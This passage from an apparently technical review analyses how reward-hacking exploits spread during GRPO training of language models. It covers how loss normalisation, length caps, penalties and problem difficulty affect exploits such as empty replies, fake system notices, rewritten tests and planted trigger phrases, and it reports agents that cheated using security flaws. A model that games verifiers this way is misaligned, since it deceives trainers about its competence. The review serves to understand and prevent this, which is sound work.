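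The main alternative is a token-level loss, which sums the updates for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show that this loss has its own bias, because it weights each side of the update, accepted or rejected, in proportion to its average length. When failures are longer than successes, the update consists mostly of penalties. Failures are often longer; for example, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that, under GRPO, wrong responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base tended to be longer than correct ones.

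In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the token-level loss generally worked better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the length-divided loss for Qwen3-1.7B, with gaps in average accuracy of under three points. A compromise that averages over tokens separately for accepted and rejected responses was usually among the best.

The two losses differ far more for an exploit. In a group of eight, for example, the verifier might accept a 5-token exploit and reject seven honest attempts of 500 tokens each.

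| Loss | Weight of each exploit token | Weight of each honest token |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by response length | 1/40 | 1/4,000 |
| Averages over all tokens in the group | 1/3,505 | 1/3,505 |

Dividing by length gives the exploit's tokens about 88 times more weight than the token-level loss does. It leaves the honest tokens almost unchanged.

Under the token-level loss, a short exploit gains weight later in the takeoff. Once seven of the eight responses are the exploit, the group has 535 tokens, so each token counts about 6.6 times as much as before. This could make the last stage of a collapse more abrupt.

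However, policies can learn short exploits without the division by length. Lyu and colleagues used a token-level loss, and an exploit still spread in 12 of their 36 main runs and in all six two-pattern runs. Egashira and colleagues got the same collapse on "python" with Dr. GRPO as with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses a token-level loss.

### The same probability at different lengths

The simple model of takeoff can show what length does by itself. Suppose the verifier rewards one exact string of $T$ tokens, and let $q_t$ be the probability of its token $t$ given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole string is $P$, the product of the $q_t$. If each position has its own logit and the loss doesn't divide by length, the logit at position $t$ rises at the rate $\eta D P(1-q_t)$, and the string's log-probability rises at the rate

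$$\frac{d\ln P}{dt}=\eta D P\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-q_t)^2.$$

With a single token, the growth equation is the same as before. With several tokens, each reward raises the probability of every token in the string, and these increases multiply. The table gives the initial speed, relative to a one-token exploit, for strings that all start at a probability of 0.1%, with the uncertainty spread evenly over their tokens.

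| Tokens | Probability of each token | Speed without division by length | Speed with division by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.4 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.3 | 0.042 |
| 500 | 98.6% | 0.09 | 0.0002 |

Without the division, the probability of a string of 3 to 30 tokens grows slightly faster than that of a single token with the same starting probability. At 500 tokens it grows about ten times more slowly than for a single token, because each token is already nearly certain and has little room to improve. But real long exploits probably don't spread their uncertainty evenly across tokens. If one token decides whether the exploit happens and the rest follow almost automatically, a 500-token exploit grows as fast as a one-token exploit without the division, and 500 times more slowly with the division.

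In the model, length has little effect under one common loss but a large effect under another. The 500-fold figure is probably too large for real training. Honest answers are long too, so a trainer who divides by length would normally use a step size that suits long responses, and clipping limits how much a batch can change the token probabilities of a short one.

None of the studies cited here varies length while holding probability and breadth fixed. The runs by Lyu and colleagues come closest, because their patterns range from a lone "{" to 1,000 random characters. Exposure doesn't depend on length, yet it correctly identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs that had one. If length had a large effect, exposure should have failed in some of those runs. But most of the patterns are short, and the runs used the token-level loss, under which the model predicts that length has little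 effect.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. The researchers could plant a 5-token string and a 200-token string at equal doses, use a judge that always accepts both, and train under each loss.

### Limits and penalties on length

Trainers cap the length of responses, at 1,536 tokens in the runs by Lyu and colleagues and at 2,048 in those by Egashira and colleagues. An honest attempt that reaches the cap before giving an answer usually gets no reward, so the cap lowers the acceptance rate of ordinary answers, which an exploit's breadth has to exceed. Suppose a policy could solve 40% of the problems but reaches the cap before answering on a quarter of those. Its ordinary answers then pass only 30% of the time, and a phrase that the judge accepts on 35% of prompts earns more reward than honest work. Without the cap, the phrase would earn less.

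Some trainers also subtract reward for long reasoning, to make the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek describes such a penalty in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The penalty is

$$-\min\left\{C_{\max},\;k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length and $C_{\max}$ is the largest deduction. The factor $k(b)$ shrinks as the requested effort $b$ rises, so the model pays less for long reasoning when the user asks for more effort.

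An exploit with no reasoning incurs no penalty. If the penalty lowers the reward for ordinary answers by $c$ on average, the condition for the exploit to spread changes from $b > a$ to $b > a - c$, where $b$ is again its breadth and $a$ is the acceptance rate of ordinary answers.

The penalty also causes updates when the verifier accepts all eight responses in a group, where GRPO would normally make none. Suppose one of the eight is an empty reply with reward 1, and the other seven are correct answers that each lose 0.1 to the penalty. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the empty reply has an advantage of 2.47, as large as if it had been the only accepted response. DeepSeek only subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves an advantage of about 0.09. Policies could therefore abandon correct answers for an exploit even after they have learned to solve the problems, although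 none of the studies cited here tests this.

### Replies that finish first

Large training systems often generate responses continuously and update the policy whenever enough of them have finished. Short responses finish first. DeepSeek reports that they dominate the first training batches, and its system can discard early short samples to keep the model from overfitting to them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns of the same problem and of false correlations between length and reward. Solar Open 2's developers generate several batches' worth of responses before the first update, sort them by length and fill each batch with responses from across the range of lengths.

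As a made-up example of the skew, if 1,000 responses are in progress and 1% of them are a 5-token exploit, about ten exploits finish almost at once. All ten would go into a first batch of 256 and make up 4% of it instead of 1%. The effect fades as the longer responses arrive, because the system eventually receives every response it started. A fourfold boost to one or two batches is unlikely to matter much if a takeoff needs dozens or hundreds of rewards.

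Discarding slow responses can create a lasting skew toward short exploits. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a training system that, in most rounds, starts 25% more prompts and 25% more responses per prompt than it needs and keeps the first ones to finish. This shortened the longest response in a round by a factor of up to 8.9. A very short exploit would nearly always be among the responses kept, so its share of the training data, and therefore its exposure, could rise by a factor of up to 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. This gain is modest next to the differences in propensity between exploits. The system also runs occasional long rounds for the prompts that need them, which reduces the gain a little.

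### Runs that ended in empty replies

The shortest possible exploit is to write nothing. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) observed it in *AdvJudge-Zero*, where they used GRPO to train a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 problems from MATH with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did ten runs with different random seeds, each with 500 steps of 16 responses, or 8,000 responses per run. They counted a run as collapsed if it produced at least 200 false positives.

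Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of the ten on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Across all 20 runs, the judge wrongly approved 13,190 responses, 88% of which were empty. The average response on MATH had shrunk to 34 words by the last 30 steps, compared with 85 words in runs against a copy of the judge fine-tuned to resist manipulation. None of the runs against that copy collapsed on either dataset.

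The 88% overstates how consistently the policy learned to write nothing. One GSM8K run produced 5,629 false positives, 43% of the total, and its responses averaged zero words at the end. The other two collapsed GSM8K runs ended at averages of 34 and 40 words.

Some runs also ended with short replies that had earned little reward. Two of the ten MATH runs against the fine-tuned judge ended with fewer than 30 words per response, and one GSM8K run against it ended at zero words with only 68 false positives. The learning rate was 500 times the one Lyu and colleagues used, although the two groups trained different sets of parameters. Instability may therefore have shortened some of the replies, and the judge's errors may then have rewarded them.

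In another experiment, Li and colleagues used Omni-Judge, a judge that accepts certain short strings but rejects empty replies. The policy never wrote those strings in training and did not collapse. As with "python", the exploit was short and would have been rewarded, but the policy's propensity to produce it was too low.

### Long exploits that policies learned

Policies have learned much longer exploits when the verifier accepted them. The test-overwriting policies of Wu and Tang, of Deng and colleagues, and of Wong, Engels and Nanda had to write a whole fake test function, usually alongside an attempted solution. Such a function is fairly predictable after its first line, so its length lowers its probability only a little.

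Li and colleagues found a long exploit when they replaced Qwen3-30B with general-verifier, a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. This judge approved solutions that broke off or contained no answer, because it made up an answer while grading them. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each were false positives. The same small policy learned to give either empty replies or unfinished solutions, depending on the judge's weakness.

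Egashira and colleagues saw the longest replies when they introduced a verifier error that rewarded any response containing "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt that already appeared in 12.8% of responses. The policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of solving the problem, and its true accuracy ended at about 2%. Once a text has started to repeat itself, each further token is nearly certain, so extra length barely lowers the probability of the whole response. Some of the collapsing runs in this experiment produced such long responses that training slowed down, and 18 runs hit a four-hour time limit before finishing their 300 steps.

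AI agents can attempt far longer exploits. DeepSeek reports that during V4.1-Flash's training, agents often tried to cheat by exploiting recently disclosed security flaws or by getting answers from servers that host software packages. Each attempt presumably took many commands. DeepSeek tries to block these attempts and doesn't say how often they earned reward, so its report is evidence that long exploits occur in training, but not that they spread.

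Egashira and colleagues also tested length as an exploit. Their checker accepted any wrong answer whose length fell within a certain range, so a policy could earn full reward on every prompt by writing responses of the right length. The policies mostly failed to learn this. The checker usually accepted less than 30% of wrong answers, and training was only delayed. With wider ranges, this share sometimes rose to about 50%, and accuracy stalled below that of a clean run.

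The policies exploited length ranges around 300 tokens the most. Under a perfect checker, their responses also settled at an average of about 300 tokens, so the easiest length to exploit was the one they already tended to write.

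## When does honest problem solving hold an exploit back?

Correct reasoning is a general skill that earns reward on many prompts, so the updates that reinforce it should be similar across prompts and carry over from one to another, much like those for a universal exploit. It is also far more common than some exploits at the start of training. The policy trained by Lyu and colleagues solved 16.6% of their hard problems before training, or about 42 correct answers in every 256 responses. Some exploits that later grew quickly started with only about two accepted responses per step.

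This lead doesn't determine whether honest solving holds an exploit back, because a mistaken verifier gives an exploit the same reward as a correct solution. If a group contains one of each, both get the same advantage and training favors neither. Honest solving slows an exploit only indirectly, by raising the average reward that GRPO compares each response with. The more problems the policy can solve, the more honest solving raises that average.

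### What an accepted exploit is worth

When the verifier accepts a share $q$ of the responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of about $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each rejected one has about $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$.

On hard problems, where the verifier accepts perhaps 20% of responses, an accepted exploit gets $\sqrt{0.8/0.2}$, or 2.0, and a rejected one gets −0.5. On easier problems, where it accepts 65%, an accepted exploit gets $\sqrt{0.35/0.65}$, or 0.73, and a rejected one gets −1.36. Moving from the hard problems to the easier ones therefore shrinks the reward for an accepted exploit by a factor of 2.7 and increases the penalty for a rejected one by the same factor.

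An exploit with breadth $b$ collects the positive advantage on a share $b$ of prompts and the negative one on the rest. Its average advantage is

$$b\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}-(1-b)\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}=\frac{b-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The table works this out for three strings that Lyu and colleagues planted, using the breadths they measured for one judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

| Exploit | Breadth | Average advantage at $q=0.2$ | Average advantage at $q=0.65$ |
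|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim that the answer is provable | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Claim that an advanced algorithm confirmed the answer | 0.61 | 1.03 | −0.08 |
| Fake system notice | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.73 |

All three strings gain on the hard problems. On the easy problems, only the broadest string gains, and less than a third as fast as on the hard ones. Easy problems therefore hold back narrow and medium-breadth exploits far more than ones that work on every prompt.

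### The same judges on hard and easy problems

Lyu and colleagues tested this by training on a hard set and an easy set of 2,229 problems each. They sampled the untrained policy eight times on every candidate problem. The hard set contained problems it solved once or twice, and the easy set problems it solved five to seven times. The two runs in each of twelve pairs had the same judge, starting policy and random seed, and differed only in the problems.

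In seven of the twelve pairs, an exploit took off on the hard problems and none did on the easy ones. In the other five, no exploit took off on either set. This split is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016, or 0.031 after correcting for the study's other tests). During the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on the hard problems and 61% to 67% on the easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard set. The judges accepted 14.7% of the exploit strings on both sets, so they weren't stricter with exploits on the easy problems.

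The factor of 2.6 probably isn't the whole explanation. Some patterns in the easy runs had an exposure as high as 9.4 rewarded responses per step and still didn't spread. On hard problems, the timing formula fitted to the study's takeoffs predicts that such a pattern would take off at about step 28. An advantage 2.6 times smaller might delay that to step 73, but the runs lasted 300 steps. The penalty for rejected exploits explains the rest, at least for patterns that the judge accepts no more often than the policy's ordinary answers.

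The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, and the researchers didn't train on both kinds from a single source. They did find that the gap in acceptance rates was almost as large within one source. Training lasted only 300 steps, so a very broad exploit might still have spread later on the easy set.

### When honest reward is scarce

Coding experiments also link hacking to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. When Wu and Tang replaced their mix of medium and hard LeetCode problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the easier problems, did go back to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses counted toward each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was tighter. This is better evidence because the limit changed how much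 reward honest solutions earned without changing the problems.

Lyu and colleagues cite a similar finding from CATCH, a 2026 testbed for reinforcement learning on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. They report that the model's initial propensity to hack and how hard it is to earn reward both affect when hacking emerges in CATCH.

Difficulty may also make a model more likely to try an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing models on three text-based puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. The models also had access to a simulated file system containing a hidden solution and source code with a bug they could exploit. Each puzzle had five difficulty levels, with harder levels of Wordle allowing fewer guesses, for example, and each model played ten games of each puzzle at each level. For most models and puzzles, the share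 of games with a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

This experiment involved no training, so a larger advantage can't explain the rise. The sample was also small, with ten games per combination. But if the same tendency holds during training, hard problems help an exploit in two ways, because the policy tries it more often and each success gets a larger advantage.

### A race between two learning curves

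The simple growth model can show how much an exploit's growth depends on ordinary answers passing more often as the policy learns. Suppose the policy's honest accuracy rises steadily from 20% to 90% over the first 100 steps and then stays there, and an exploit starts at 1% of responses. The step size is the same arbitrary one as before.

An exploit that the verifier always accepts reaches half of all responses at about step 14. An exploit accepted 80% of the time gets there at about step 20. An exploit accepted half the time climbs to only about 2.7% of responses by step 43, when honest accuracy passes 50%, and then declines.

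An exploit that the verifier always accepts keeps an advantage as long as honest attempts sometimes fail, so learning to solve problems honestly can only delay it. An exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses takes about 101 steps to spread if ordinary answers never pass, and about 660 if honest solving improves during training. A training run may end before then, so honest solving can hold back even a universal exploit in practice.

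### Planted words in an arithmetic task

The most controlled evidence on how honest learning and an exploit interact comes from experiments in which Egashira and colleagues altered the checker. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker.

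After training, they tested each model on 500 new problems with 16 responses per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect checker | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Also accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
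| Also accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Also accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors in the checker did little harm even when it accepted half of all wrong answers. Repeating the main experiments with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

The Qwen policy trained on "Certainly" could still solve the problems, but it had not learned to solve them consistently. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it found the right answer to 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% for the cleanly trained model and 86.2% for the untrained one. The policy trained on "python" found the right answer to only 4.0% of problems in 16 attempts.

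The words led to different results because each came with its own style of response. "Certainly" came with mostly correct arithmetic, and "python" came with code with invented output.

The checker that accepted nearly right answers caused a stall much like the one with "Certainly", probably because getting close requires most of the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses only above or only below the right answer. This halved the range of rewarded answers but did more damage, especially to OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy to always overestimate or always underestimate. A checker with a lower error rate before training therefore doesn't necessarily do less harm.

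### Phrases that go with right or wrong answers

Egashira and colleagues measure how well a trigger fits with honest solving by its *conditional advantage*. They score the policy's responses with the perfect checker, compute each response's advantage $A^*$ within its group, and average it over the set $S_t$ of responses that contain the trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

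The value is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than the others in their groups, and negative if they are correct less often.

They then tested this on many triggers, using OLMo3-7B. They drew 10,240 responses from the untrained model and looked for three-token sequences that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. After dropping sequences with symbols, they had 149 candidates, of which 30 had a positive conditional advantage. They trained a separate model for each of those 30 and for each of a random quarter of the other 119, using a checker that accepted any response containing the chosen sequence. These four runs show the main outcomes.

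| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that appeared alongside correct answers caused a stall whether they were common or rare. Phrases that appeared alongside wrong answers caused a collapse if common but did little harm if rarer. The policy rewarded for "let me verify" stopped writing it and learned arithmetic about as well as with a perfect checker.

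The last result is hard to reconcile with the growth equation. The checker accepted every response that contained "let me verify", so the phrase had a breadth of 1 and a positive average advantage in training, and according to the equation it should have spread. Egashira and colleagues explain that correct rewards don't reinforce such a phrase, so it becomes less common.

The group size makes this plausible. With four responses per problem, a phrase that appears in 5.9% of responses shows up in only about 22% of groups. In the other 78%, the checker works properly, and training favors the style of solution that tends to be right. If solutions in that style rarely include "let me verify", the phrase can disappear before it has been rewarded enough to spread. A phrase that appears in 12.8% of responses shows up in about 42% of groups, so its rewards can more easily outweigh this effect.

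Honest learning can therefore hold back a universal exploit by changing how the policy writes, which makes the exploit rarer as a by-product. The simple model leaves this effect out. But the experiment has one run per phrase and covers a narrow range of starting rates, so it can't locate the dividing line. The triggers were also phrases that already appeared in ordinary solutions, whereas a lone "{" or an empty reply replaces the solution altogether.

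### Triggers that pay only some of the time

In another set of runs, the altered checker accepted wrong answers containing the trigger only some of the time. When it accepted those with "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower than with a perfect checker but didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy at first fell as it had before, then began to recover at about step 100 but ended lower than with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted them half the time, the policies didn't exploit "python" and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Rewarding "Certainly" or near misses also did less damage when the checker did so less reliably.

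Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. That can't be quite right under the definition above, because the perfect checker gives the same score however often the altered checker rewards the trigger. How fast the policy learns the exploit compared with how fast it learns to solve problems explains the result better, since a trigger rewarded half the time earns less than ordinary answers once the policy solves more than half the problems.

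The recovery at 80% probably has a further cause. If the trigger is always rewarded, a wrong answer that contains it gets the same reward as a right one, so once a policy always uses the trigger, the reward no longer favors correct answers. If the trigger is rewarded 80% of the time, a right answer still always gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer with the trigger gets 0.8 on average. This small gap of 0.2 favors correct answers even when every response contains the trigger.

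### Lock-in

GRPO makes no update from a group whose responses all earn the same reward. For a group of $G$ responses, this happens with probability

$$q^G+(1-q)^G,$$

where $q$ is the policy's acceptance rate on that prompt. Suppose 99% of responses are the exploit and the rest are honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time. The verifier then accepts 99.2% of responses, and about 94% of groups of eight produce no update.

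The other 6% of groups don't move the policy back toward honest solving either. Since the exploit never fails, any rejected response in those groups must be a failed honest attempt. GRPO makes that attempt less likely and everything else in the group slightly more likely. A successful honest attempt gets no more reward than the exploit, so honest solving never has an advantage. *Lock-in* here means that the policy can't return to honest work by learning from the same verifier, however long training continues.

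The policies that Egashira and colleagues trained with near misses reached this state by about step 50. Gupta and Joshi report that in the runs where a very small model collapsed into empty replies, the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

Groups without an update are common even with a reliable checker. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school arithmetic with four responses per problem. Of the 800 groups they logged from one run, 69% had identical rewards, mostly because every response was wrong. Such groups are more common than the average accuracy would suggest because some problems are nearly always too hard for a given policy and others are nearly always easy.

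Their fix is to compare each response with a fixed reference instead of the group's average, so an accepted response always gets +1 and a rejected one −1. With groups of four, test accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a standard method and 25.5% for the untrained model. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to about four points.

A fixed reference might help against an exploit that sometimes fails. When the verifier rejects all eight copies of the exploit on a prompt, GRPO makes no update, but training with a fixed reference would make the exploit less likely. It wouldn't help against an exploit that always passes, because all the responses would get +1 and training would keep reinforcing the exploit. Nie and colleagues used a correct checker, so they didn't test either case.

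### When one exploit replaces another

Lock-in is weaker when an exploit's breadth is below 1, and other exploits are then in a better position to benefit than honest solving is. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern took off after the first. In all six, the judge accepted the second pattern on more of the audit problems than the first, and accepted it more often between the two takeoffs.

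The clearest cases are four runs in which the researchers had planted two patterns and the narrower one took off first because the policy wrote it more often. In three of them, the broader pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the narrower one by step 300. The broader pattern's exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46, below the lowest level at which any pattern took off first. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the broader pattern by then, so the narrower one was not replaced.

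In one pairing, the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. Once "{" fills nearly every group, the group's acceptance rate is about 0.69, and training reinforces another behavior only if its rate is higher. "Thought process:" is 0.17 above that rate. Honest attempts at the hard problems pass only about 20% of the time, which is 0.49 below it, so training suppresses them. Correct solutions still earn a large advantage on the 31% of problems where "{" fails, but the negative advantages of failed honest attempts on problems where "{" works outweigh it.

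Early in training, an exploit competes with honest answers that often fail, and the exploit that the policy most often samples and gets rewarded for spreads first. Later, exploits compete mainly with each other, and the one with the highest acceptance rate from the judge takes over. A run can therefore begin with a fairly narrow exploit and shift toward a universal one, as long as the policy still samples the universal one occasionally.

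### Occasional use of a trusted verifier

A trainer whose reliable verifier is slow or expensive could use it for only some of the steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this by switching between the altered checker and the perfect one. For triggers that had caused a stall, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was usually enough to turn the stall into a delay. For "python", one step in ten only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step.

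Lock-in explains why so little checking was enough to fix the stalls. Once every response contains "Certainly", the steps with the altered checker produce almost no updates, so they don't undo what the policy learns on the trusted steps. The policy learns on only a tenth of the steps, but those steps reward correct answers. In most of these runs it kept using the trigger, since the perfect checker doesn't penalize a correct answer that begins with "Certainly".

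With "python", the altered checker rewards invented output on nine steps out of ten, and the perfect checker rejects it on the tenth. On average this is like a trigger that is rewarded 90% of the time, while using the perfect checker on every second step is like a trigger that is rewarded half the time. The policies didn't collapse in either of the two situations where "python" was rewarded half the time, which suggests that the condition for an exploit to spread is roughly the same whether the verifier fails at random or on a schedule.

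By this reasoning, the amount of trusted checking a trainer needs depends on how well the policy solves the problems. If a share $f$ of steps uses the trusted verifier, an exploit that always fools the other verifier has an effective breadth of $1-f$, and it stops spreading once honest accuracy exceeds that. A policy that solves 90% of its problems would need trusted checks on just over 10% of steps, and one that solves 20% would need them on just over 80%. The exploit did not take over in the runs with "python", even though they started with less trusted checking than this, presumably because the policies improved quickly enough to pass 50% honest accuracy first.
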